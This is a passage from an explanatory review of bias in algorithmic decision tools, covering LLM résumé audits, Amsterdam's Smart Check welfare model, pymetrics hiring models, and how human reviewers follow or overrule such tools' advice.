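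These results fit poorly with a deliberate policy of helping disadvantaged groups. The models showed the preference even when the prompt told them to ignore race and gender. Post-training also worked against disabled applicants in Wang's experiment and against older ones in Bone's. Models from the same company differ widely. Claude 3 Haiku had a gender gap of 5.8 points and no clear race gap, while Claude Haiku 4.5 significantly favoured Black names.

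Overcorrection is the most plausible of the three explanations. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already used the word "overdebiasing" for a bias against men in résumé scores, and Castleman and colleagues also suspect that attempts to reduce bias went too far. The preference was stronger in post-trained models than in base models, which supports this explanation. But the base models already leaned very slightly against white men, so no bias in their favor needed correcting. It may be more accurate to call the preference a side effect of training on examples that defend some groups more often than others.

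Some models come close to equal treatment, but the result depends on the audit. GPT-5 chose applicants at nearly equal rates in Castleman's experiment. GPT-5 and all the other post-trained models favoured women in Wang's experiment, which stated each applicant's gender and used enough pairs to detect small effects.

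## Two debiased systems in real use

Audits with invented applicants can't show how a corrected tool will treat real applicants. Companies and governments seldom share data from real use, but two cases are unusually well documented. Amsterdam built a tool to select welfare applications for investigation, and the company pymetrics built hiring tools for 156 employers. Both measured and corrected bias during training, but group differences still appeared once the tools were in use.

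### How Amsterdam chose its measure

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to screen new welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, a task its caseworkers had been doing. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

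The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

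The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through a public records request, and the city ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
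| False positive rate: wrong flags among people who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags among all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: wrong flags among all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage on three of the measures, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags on them were more often mistaken.

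The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also more practical because a city can calculate it from the flagged cases alone, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing which of the other applications were in order.

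The choice has a drawback for people who have done nothing wrong. The two measures are related by

false positive rate = false positive share / (1 − base rate)

The figures in the table imply that 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70 percent, the false positive rate would still have been 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones. The 47 and 60 percent figures depend on the judgement of city staff, so they don't prove that non-Dutch applicants made more errors.

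### The correction and the pilot

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

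The city tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

The developers reweighted the training data, as in Kamiran and Calders's method, to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and the label "worth investigating". After they retrained the model, the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished.

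The developers did not try to correct other differences. The retrained model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Better information about applicants can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

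Some people had objected to the project before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the data by nationality wouldn't guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, partly because its tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, also said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

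In 2023 Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 new applications. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) This time the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

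The city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

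Amsterdam then returned to the caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. After the journalists published their findings, a spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. The spokesperson added that Amsterdam had long favoured trust over punishing mistakes, but that national rules limited what a city could do.

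### Why the bias may have reversed

The cut-off probably explains much of the increase in investigations. More than half of the training records had the label "worth investigating", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in the real population. A model trained on such records gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 50 percent of the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserve investigation. In the training population, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Among real applicants, the odds become

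1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a probability of about 9 percent. For a true probability of 56 percent, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the two populations differ only in their base rates. That is doubtful, because the training data contained people whom staff had already picked out for investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cut-off was too low, and that the city could easily have raised it.

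The reason the bias changed direction is much less clear. A low cut-off produces more wrong flags in every group but doesn't obviously move the disadvantage from one group to another. Reweighting alone can't explain the reversal for gender either, because the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in the earlier tests. Unless the result was chance, something else must have changed between those tests and the pilot.

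Two explanations are possible, though both are conjecture. The applicants may have been different. The weights balanced nationality and label in the old records, so they would have overcorrected if the link between the two was weaker among the people who applied in 2023. Or the investigators may have judged cases differently. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator decides that the application didn't deserve attention, and that standard may have changed when the decisions began to have consequences.

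Chance is also hard to rule out with so few applications. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men. A 22 percent higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 146 of them. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, that probability would be below 1 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of wrong flags as well as the 22 percent difference.

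The audit had limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists received only totals. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis, although the differences didn't change the main findings.

### Models built from example employees

The pymetrics data cover hundreds of models and four years of use, whereas Amsterdam had one model and a small pilot. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

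Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. The models used their gameplay and never received a name or résumé, which removed the signs of group membership that most studies of hiring tools examine. But people from different groups may still play differently. In an interview by Smith (2026), published as *Q&A*, Bana mentions a game that measures how much risk applicants will take by having them pop balloons. Someone living in poverty may have a different attitude to risk from someone who has never missed a meal.

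For each role, the employer selected at least 50 of its employees who already did the job. Their gameplay became the model's positive examples, and random profiles from pymetrics's database became the negative ones. The model learned to tell the two apart and gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. By pymetrics's standard method, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average 58 percent of applicants passed, and since a position attracted about 2,400 applications, recruiters were unlikely to consider the rest.

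The label was therefore close to a measure of whether someone plays like the company's current employees, which isn't the same as whether they would do the job well. If most of the example employees belong to one group, a model can favour a style of play that is more common in that group, even if that style has nothing to do with the work. pymetrics (2023) itself named biased datasets as a basic source of bias in AI.

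The company tried to prevent this. Its stated procedure, according to *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, was to check each candidate model against the four-fifths rule before use and retrain until one passed. Bommasani and colleagues note that researchers in a study funded by pymetrics inspected seven models and found that the training included this constraint.

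A model can pass such a check and still fail with real applicants. The people in the test may differ from those who later apply, which may also explain Amsterdam's results. A model may also pass by luck. Suppose its true recommendation rates are 50 percent for one group and 39 percent for another, an impact ratio of 0.78. In a test with 200 people from each group, the measured ratio would reach 0.8 about 41 percent of the time. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes has several chances to pick a lucky one. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, warn of further problems when developers train models to pass such tests, including the possibility of gaming them.

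Nobody has shown which of these problems affected pymetrics. Bana suspects that gameplay acted as a proxy for race and that the example employees weren't very diverse, but she stresses that the study has no causal evidence. The researchers couldn't see who the example employees were.

### How pooled figures hid the disparities

An earlier analysis by pymetrics, which combined all applications regardless of job or employer, had found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. When Bommasani and colleagues combined applications the same way, they got a similar result. The tools recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

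They then examined each position separately, using both the four-fifths rule and a significance test. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 percent. They tested a group only in positions where at least 30 of its members had stated their race.

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
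|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Without the correction for multiple tests, 136 positions, or 17.6 percent, would show adverse impact against Black applicants. If the tools had recommended every group in the affected positions at the rate of the most favoured one, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

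The affected positions made up about a tenth of the positions tested but received 26 percent of Black people's applications because they were popular. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) incorrectly gives that figure as a share of Black applicants. 30.70 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position.

Stanford HAI illustrates how pooling can hide disparities with opposite ones that cancel out, as gender gaps in engineering and nursing can. Pooling can also hide a disparity when there is no opposite one. Suppose a vendor screens for ten positions with applicant pools of the same size and racial mix. In nine of them, it recommends 58 percent of both white and Black applicants. In the tenth, it recommends 58 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60. Across all ten positions, the rates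 are 58 and 55.7 percent, a ratio of 0.96.

This kind of dilution probably mattered more than cancellation. If large disparities in opposite directions had been common, many positions should have shown adverse impact against white applicants, but only four did. Smaller advantages for Black applicants in other positions may still have offset part of the gap.

Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact. In management the ratio was 0.87, with adverse impact in 5 of 34 positions. The overall ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it did so for both Black and Asian applicants.

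Differences between men and women were much smaller. Only 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men. But when the researchers divided applicants by both race and gender, 44 percent of Black women's applications and 35 percent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 26 percent for Black applicants as a whole, because the highest selection rate in a position tends to be higher when there are more groups, so the other groups are more likely to fall below four-fifths of it.

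The main weakness of these figures is that only 40 percent of applicants stated their race, and they may differ from those who didn't. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they couldn't test positions where few applicants stated their race. The data also end in 2022, soon after the company Harver bought pymetrics, so they don't show how pymetrics's current models perform. Tools that read résumés may also behave differently.

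Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver did not respond to a request for comment. Marketplace reports in *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* that it couldn't reach pymetrics. But the company had voluntarily given the researchers its data, under an agreement that left them free to publish what they found.

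### One vendor and repeated rejection

When employers rely on the same vendor, one person can also get the same answer from many of them. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. Someone who applied to two of these companies for positions with the same model got the same score twice. Few applicants did this, but different models could also give similar results because they used much of the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect later applications during that time.

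The researchers measured how often people failed at every position they tried. For comparison, they calculated how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. For someone who applies to k positions with recommendation rates s₁ to sₖ, that probability is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, all four would be rejections about 3 percent of the time. In the data, about 10 percent of people who applied to four positions were rejected for all of them. The true baseline varies with the positions each person chose, but the team accounted for this in its own calculation and also found more repeated rejection than independence would predict.

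The study's best-known figure is that 4 percent of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, or about 21 people, failed at every one. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. Repeated rejection through this vendor couldn't affect the 84 percent of applicants who applied to a single position.

Repeated rejection can be justified. If several employers want the same skill and measure it well, they will all reject someone who lacks it. The researchers had no separate information about how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they couldn't tell deserved rejections from undeserved ones.

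They also compared their results with those of Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent invented applications to large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. But Kline's team had designed its applications to be equally appealing, so differences in ability were unlikely to make one invented applicant fail everywhere. Real applicants do differ in ability, so some correlation between employers' decisions would be normal even without a shared vendor.

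To test whether people could avoid repeated rejection by applying elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. None of the 939 people with usable results failed with every model, and the least successful person was still recommended by 52. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated a more realistic search, limited to models that shared applicants with those a person had actually faced. In that simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

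A recommended applicant had only reached the group that a recruiter might consider. The researchers couldn't see whom employers then interviewed or hired, so the final disparities may have been larger or smaller than those in the recommendations.

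## How people act on the output of an AI system

After a tool makes its recommendation, most companies leave some of the decision to a person. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Reviewers may catch a tool's bias, which is one reason rules on AI often call for human oversight. But reviewers can also add their own bias. They may use the tool for some people and not others, choose unevenly among the people it recommends, accept biased advice, or overrule the tool more often for one group.

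### Which cases go to the tool

An employer can create a difference between groups before anyone reads a score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and employees have referred 40 of the men and 10 of the women. Referred applicants skip the screening tool and go straight to an interview. The tool invites half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women, so 70 men and 55 women get an interview, an impact ratio of 0.79. An audit of the tool would find no difference between the sexes, because the difference comes from the employer's decision to let referred applicants skip it.

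### Following biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Wilson and colleagues tested how people make hiring decisions when the recommendations are racially biased. They recruited people online, and 528 of them provided usable data on 1,526 decisions. The jobs were in eight high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper.

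For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men, and their work histories had received similar ratings in an earlier test. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any decision to interview him. Each remaining choice therefore included either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

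Participants made their first decision without AI. For the rest, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set. A neutral version recommended one candidate from each group. A moderately biased version favoured either white or non-white candidates, about as often as real embedding models favoured white candidates in a screening simulation. A severely biased version recommended candidates from only one group.

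| AI recommendations | Chose mostly white candidates, high-status jobs | Chose mostly white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured white candidates about 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured non-white candidates about 75% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommended only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

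Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its preference almost exactly, and they resisted only slightly when the bias was most extreme. The often-quoted figure of 90 percent applies to severe bias in high-status jobs.

The candidates in the study were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI's advice without choosing a clearly worse candidate, and might reasonably have used it to break a tie. The result doesn't show that people would reject a much better candidate on an AI system's recommendation. Even so, a bias that only affects choices between similar candidates can affect many applicants.

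Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its influence on them. Some said afterwards that its recommendations hadn't been important. These people's choices shifted by only 4 percentage points on average when the AI favoured the groups that stereotypes link with each kind of job, but by 49 points when it severely favoured the opposite groups. One possible reason is that people recognise a familiar stereotype and discount it, but don't expect bias in the other direction. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

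How closely people follow advice can also depend on the model that produced it, even when the screen looks the same. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which online participants saw eight real biographies and had to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation, such as surgeons among physicians. In each list, both occupations had equal numbers of men and women. Some participants had no help, while others saw recommendations from a simple model that weighs individual words, a small neural network, or a program that chose at random. The table shows how much more often participants correctly identified women than men, in percentage points.

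| Occupation | No help | Random | Neural network | Word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9 | +7 | +3 | +15 |
| Teacher | +10 | +3 | +2 | +7 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −13 | −3 | −16 |

With the neural network's help, participants' decisions had no significant gender gap in any of the six occupations tested. The paper calls the network unbiased, but its figures include significant gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons. A model therefore didn't have to be perfectly unbiased to help people decide more equally. The word model passed on more of its bias because people followed it more closely. They accepted 70 to 81 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 50 to 66 percent of the network's.

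Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a word-based model's choices easier to understand, but this is a guess, since participants saw no explanations. The surgeon result is weaker evidence against the word model than it seems, because there was a 13-point gap when people received random advice. An employer would face an awkward choice, since people were more accurate with the word model than with the network. In every occupation, people helped by either model were less accurate than that model alone.

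### Choosing from a balanced list

A tool can offer a list with fair numbers of men and women and let the recruiter choose, instead of recommending individuals. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested this with more than 4,900 online participants. Each read eight profiles from one profession and picked four people to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned male and female names to the profiles at random, so qualifications couldn't explain a preference for one gender.

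If gender makes no difference and four of the eight candidates are women, the chance of picking k women is

P(k) = C(4, k) × C(4, 4 − k) / C(8, 4)

If participants chose at random, the chance of picking four women would be 1/70, so one or two out of 100 participants would be expected to do so. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 did.

In ten of the 14 professions, a balanced list led to balanced choices, even in orthopaedic surgery, where only 5 percent of surgeons are women. In the other four, people still favoured one gender. Women made up 60 percent of the chosen gynaecologists and 58 percent of the nannies, but 47 percent of the urologists and 45 percent of the dermatologists. Lists with three times as many men as women, or the reverse, didn't remove the preferences for female gynaecologists and nannies. These preferences may not all count as bias. Many participants said they expected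 a friend to prefer a female gynaecologist, and patients may have good reasons for that. Few offered a similar explanation for choosing male urologists.

For gynaecologists, women made up 59 percent of people's first choices, almost the same share as among all four choices each person made. Peng and colleagues report that the bias disappeared when they looked only at first choices, but the gynaecologist result lost statistical significance mainly because the sample shrank from 400 choices to 100.

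Real lists are also ordered, and people tend to pick from the top, so fair ranking algorithms move members of an underrepresented group up the list. For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju took three lists of workers from the odd-jobs platform TaskRabbit, each with seven men and three women, and asked 1,079 online participants to pick four workers in order of preference. The table shows the percentage of women among the workers chosen.

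| Job | First pick, original order | First pick, fair ranking | All four picks, original order | All four picks, fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Fair ranking thus helped women far more when only the first pick counted. The improvement is large if a client hires one person but small if a company interviews all four. Putting the workers in random order had much of the same effect. In the moving job, it raised women's share of all four picks to 27.3 percent, so most of the gain there came from removing the original order.

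Sühr and colleagues repeated the experiment with every worker's gender switched, to separate the effect of gender from that of the workers' records. For moving jobs, with workers in the original order, the three underrepresented workers received 17.3 percent of first picks when they were men and 10.3 percent when they were women. There was almost no difference for event staffing, so the employers' bias depended on the job.

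The workers' records limited how much fair ranking could help women. In one list, the men had completed far more jobs than the women, and fair ranking raised women's share of all picks for moving jobs only from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. In another, where the records were similar, their share rose from 11.9 to 21.6 percent. Some participants also applied their own idea of fairness, deliberately choosing men for one job and women for another to balance the two, which wouldn't help a woman who wants to work as a mover.

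### Overruling the tool unevenly

When people are free to reject advice, they may do so more often for one group. Evidence from real decisions comes from Kentucky, where judges decide whether an arrested person must pay money to leave jail before trial. Since 1976 the state has scored defendants' risk of missing court or committing a new crime. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges in 2011 saw a risk category based on a score of 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 percent of those defendants without money bail.

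In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the cut-off for high risk, before and after the law, and found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50 percent. The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some judges had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright's 2025 version estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

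The likely reason is that judges can be blamed for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but not for detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, because nobody can see that mistake. A recommendation to release lets the judge share responsibility with the legislature that wrote it.

Albright found that among defendants with the same risk score, lenient recommendations helped Black defendants less than white ones, mainly because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. This gap can arise even if no judge treats defendants differently by race.

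| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 80 | 20 |
| Black defendants | 20 | 80 |
| Released without money bail, before | 30% | 30% |
| Released without money bail, after | 50% | 35% |

Before the change, 30 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants go free without paying. Afterwards, 47 percent of white defendants and 38 percent of Black defendants do. A paired test of either judge would find no bias, so an auditor would also have to compare how often different judges follow the advice.

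Albright reports that Stevenson and Doleac also found more leniency towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. A policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia from the American Constitution Society (2018) says that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed such tools, and that the tools had little effect on incarceration overall. Sühr and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who could accept or reject an algorithm's advice produced unequal outcomes, even though the algorithm was meant to make decisions more objective.

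People may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments on this in the Netherlands. In one, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from a negatively stereotyped group. The effect was just as strong when the prediction came from a human expert, so it wasn't specific to algorithms. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants. This was soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

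### When staff reduce a disparity

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have made decisions more equal by overruling a tool that scores reports of possible abuse or neglect. Staff decide which families to investigate, and a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues compared their decisions with what the tool would have done alone. The county then supplied better data, and the team repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

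| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (every high-risk case) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated more families of both races. This lower cut-off could explain some of the tool's larger racial gap, but not all of it. Even if the county had investigated only the cases in the tool's highest category, about 26 percent of the total, the gap would have been 11.7 points. Staff investigated far more cases than that with a smaller gap.

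A smaller gap doesn't show that staff were better at finding children in danger. The first analysis found the tool 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff, and the second found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result settles the question. Staff decisions also barely changed after the tool was introduced, so the figures may reflect staff carrying on as usual more than correcting the tool. An earlier study of child-welfare screening, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found no sign that staff followed recommendations differently by race in a way that would add to past injustice.

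*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it reports a randomised trial with working professionals. The trial covered 4,681 children in one US county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, but consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

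According to the February 2026 version of the paper, giving teams access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent without changing the overall rate of investigation. That estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but a broader index of harm to children showed a significant drop. The teams didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Judging from their notes, they seem to have used the score as a summary of a family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed at home.

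Access to the score also seems to have reduced a racial gap in the staff's own decisions. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. With it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. This differs from Allegheny, where the staff's decisions were more equal than the tool's.

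The finding on race is tentative because the trial included only 170 Black children, an average of about 40 in each group once the researchers divided them by risk and by access to the score. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by at least half, but chance could explain those changes. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant because of a problem with a statistical command.

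### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

Keeping a human in charge does not guarantee fairness, because people also discriminate when no software is involved. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used the fact that New York City courts assign cases to judges almost at random to estimate how many Black and white defendants would have caused problems if released. Differences in risk explained a third of the gap in release rates, and the other two thirds came from judges treating defendants of equal risk differently by race.

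In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that bias is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A tester can run a paired test on a model thousands of times, but a recruiter would notice the repetition. A developer can also examine the label and data used to train the model, while people may not know why they made a decision.

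Algorithms can also be easier to fix than people. Changing the label that the algorithm was trained to predict removed most of the racial disparity in the health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but Amsterdam had no similarly quick way to correct its caseworkers' bias.

Correcting a model has little effect if the people using it ignore its output. When many employers use the same tool, its mistakes can shut a person out of more jobs than one prejudiced recruiter could. Outsiders often can't run a company's model or see its training data, and the written reasons language models give for hiring decisions can leave out the influence of race.

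Evidence on whether people improve an algorithm's decisions is mixed. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers with the score made better and fairer decisions than the score alone would have. Their estimate comes from a simulation, because the county couldn't legally let an algorithm decide. But according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 90 percent of bail judges who could overrule an algorithm performed worse than it did. They overruled 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

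### Why the results differ

Access to extra information is part of the explanation. The social workers knew what the caller had said about the child that day, while their algorithm used only past records. Wilson's participants had only similar résumés to judge by. But extra information helps only if people give it the right weight. The bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, such as details of the charges and signs of mental illness, and most still did worse.

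Whether people notice the bias probably matters too. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on AI recommendations after noticing bias in them. Bias is hard to notice from a single recommendation, because a recruiter who sees the tool reject one woman can't tell whether it rejects women too often.

Workload and stakes also differed. Wilson's participants had four minutes for each decision and faced no consequences for bad choices. The social workers discussed each family as a group, and a mistake could leave a child in danger. The score seemed to help them most in complicated cases. But higher stakes don't always lead to fairer decisions, since fear of blame gave Kentucky's judges a reason to be harsh. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the results.

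### Remedies aimed at reviewers

Employers often try to reduce bias through training, sometimes with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. Wilson and colleagues gave half of their participants such a test before the hiring task and half afterwards. Taking the test first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13 percent. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. They also found no significant effect on how closely people followed the AI. The test may have weakened stereotypes about jobs without making people check the recommendations more carefully. Scores on the test didn't predict people's choices, so a simple reminder about stereotypes might work as well.

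People may catch more of an AI system's errors if disagreeing with it is easier. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that they believed an AI system had taken from company reports. People who had to correct wrong figures accepted more errors than people who only had to mark them. The experiment didn't involve bias between groups, but it suggests a problem with a common safeguard. If recruiters must write a justification only when they reject an AI system's advice, accepting it takes less work. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that difference.

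Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in the same experiment. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked automation. Beck and colleagues therefore recommend considering who does the reviewing. They didn't test whether making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

Explaining a tool's advice reduced over-reliance in only some of the experiments that Wilson and colleagues review. Explanations seem more useful when the task is difficult. Group decisions may also help, since in Grimon and Mills's trial, access to the score improved equality more in larger teams. But the county didn't assign workers to teams at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

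Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and an early improvement may fade. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied Kentucky's 2011 reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges had gone back "to their prior ways". By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial gain had disappeared.

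## When decisions become the next round of data

When a company stores its hiring decisions and retrains its tool on them, the tool's earlier choices determine what it can learn next. A tool that treated every group alike at first can become biased this way over repeated rounds of decisions. Bias can also grow within a single training run.

### What the records leave out

An employer has performance records only for the people it hired, a problem called selective labels. Courts have the same problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them.

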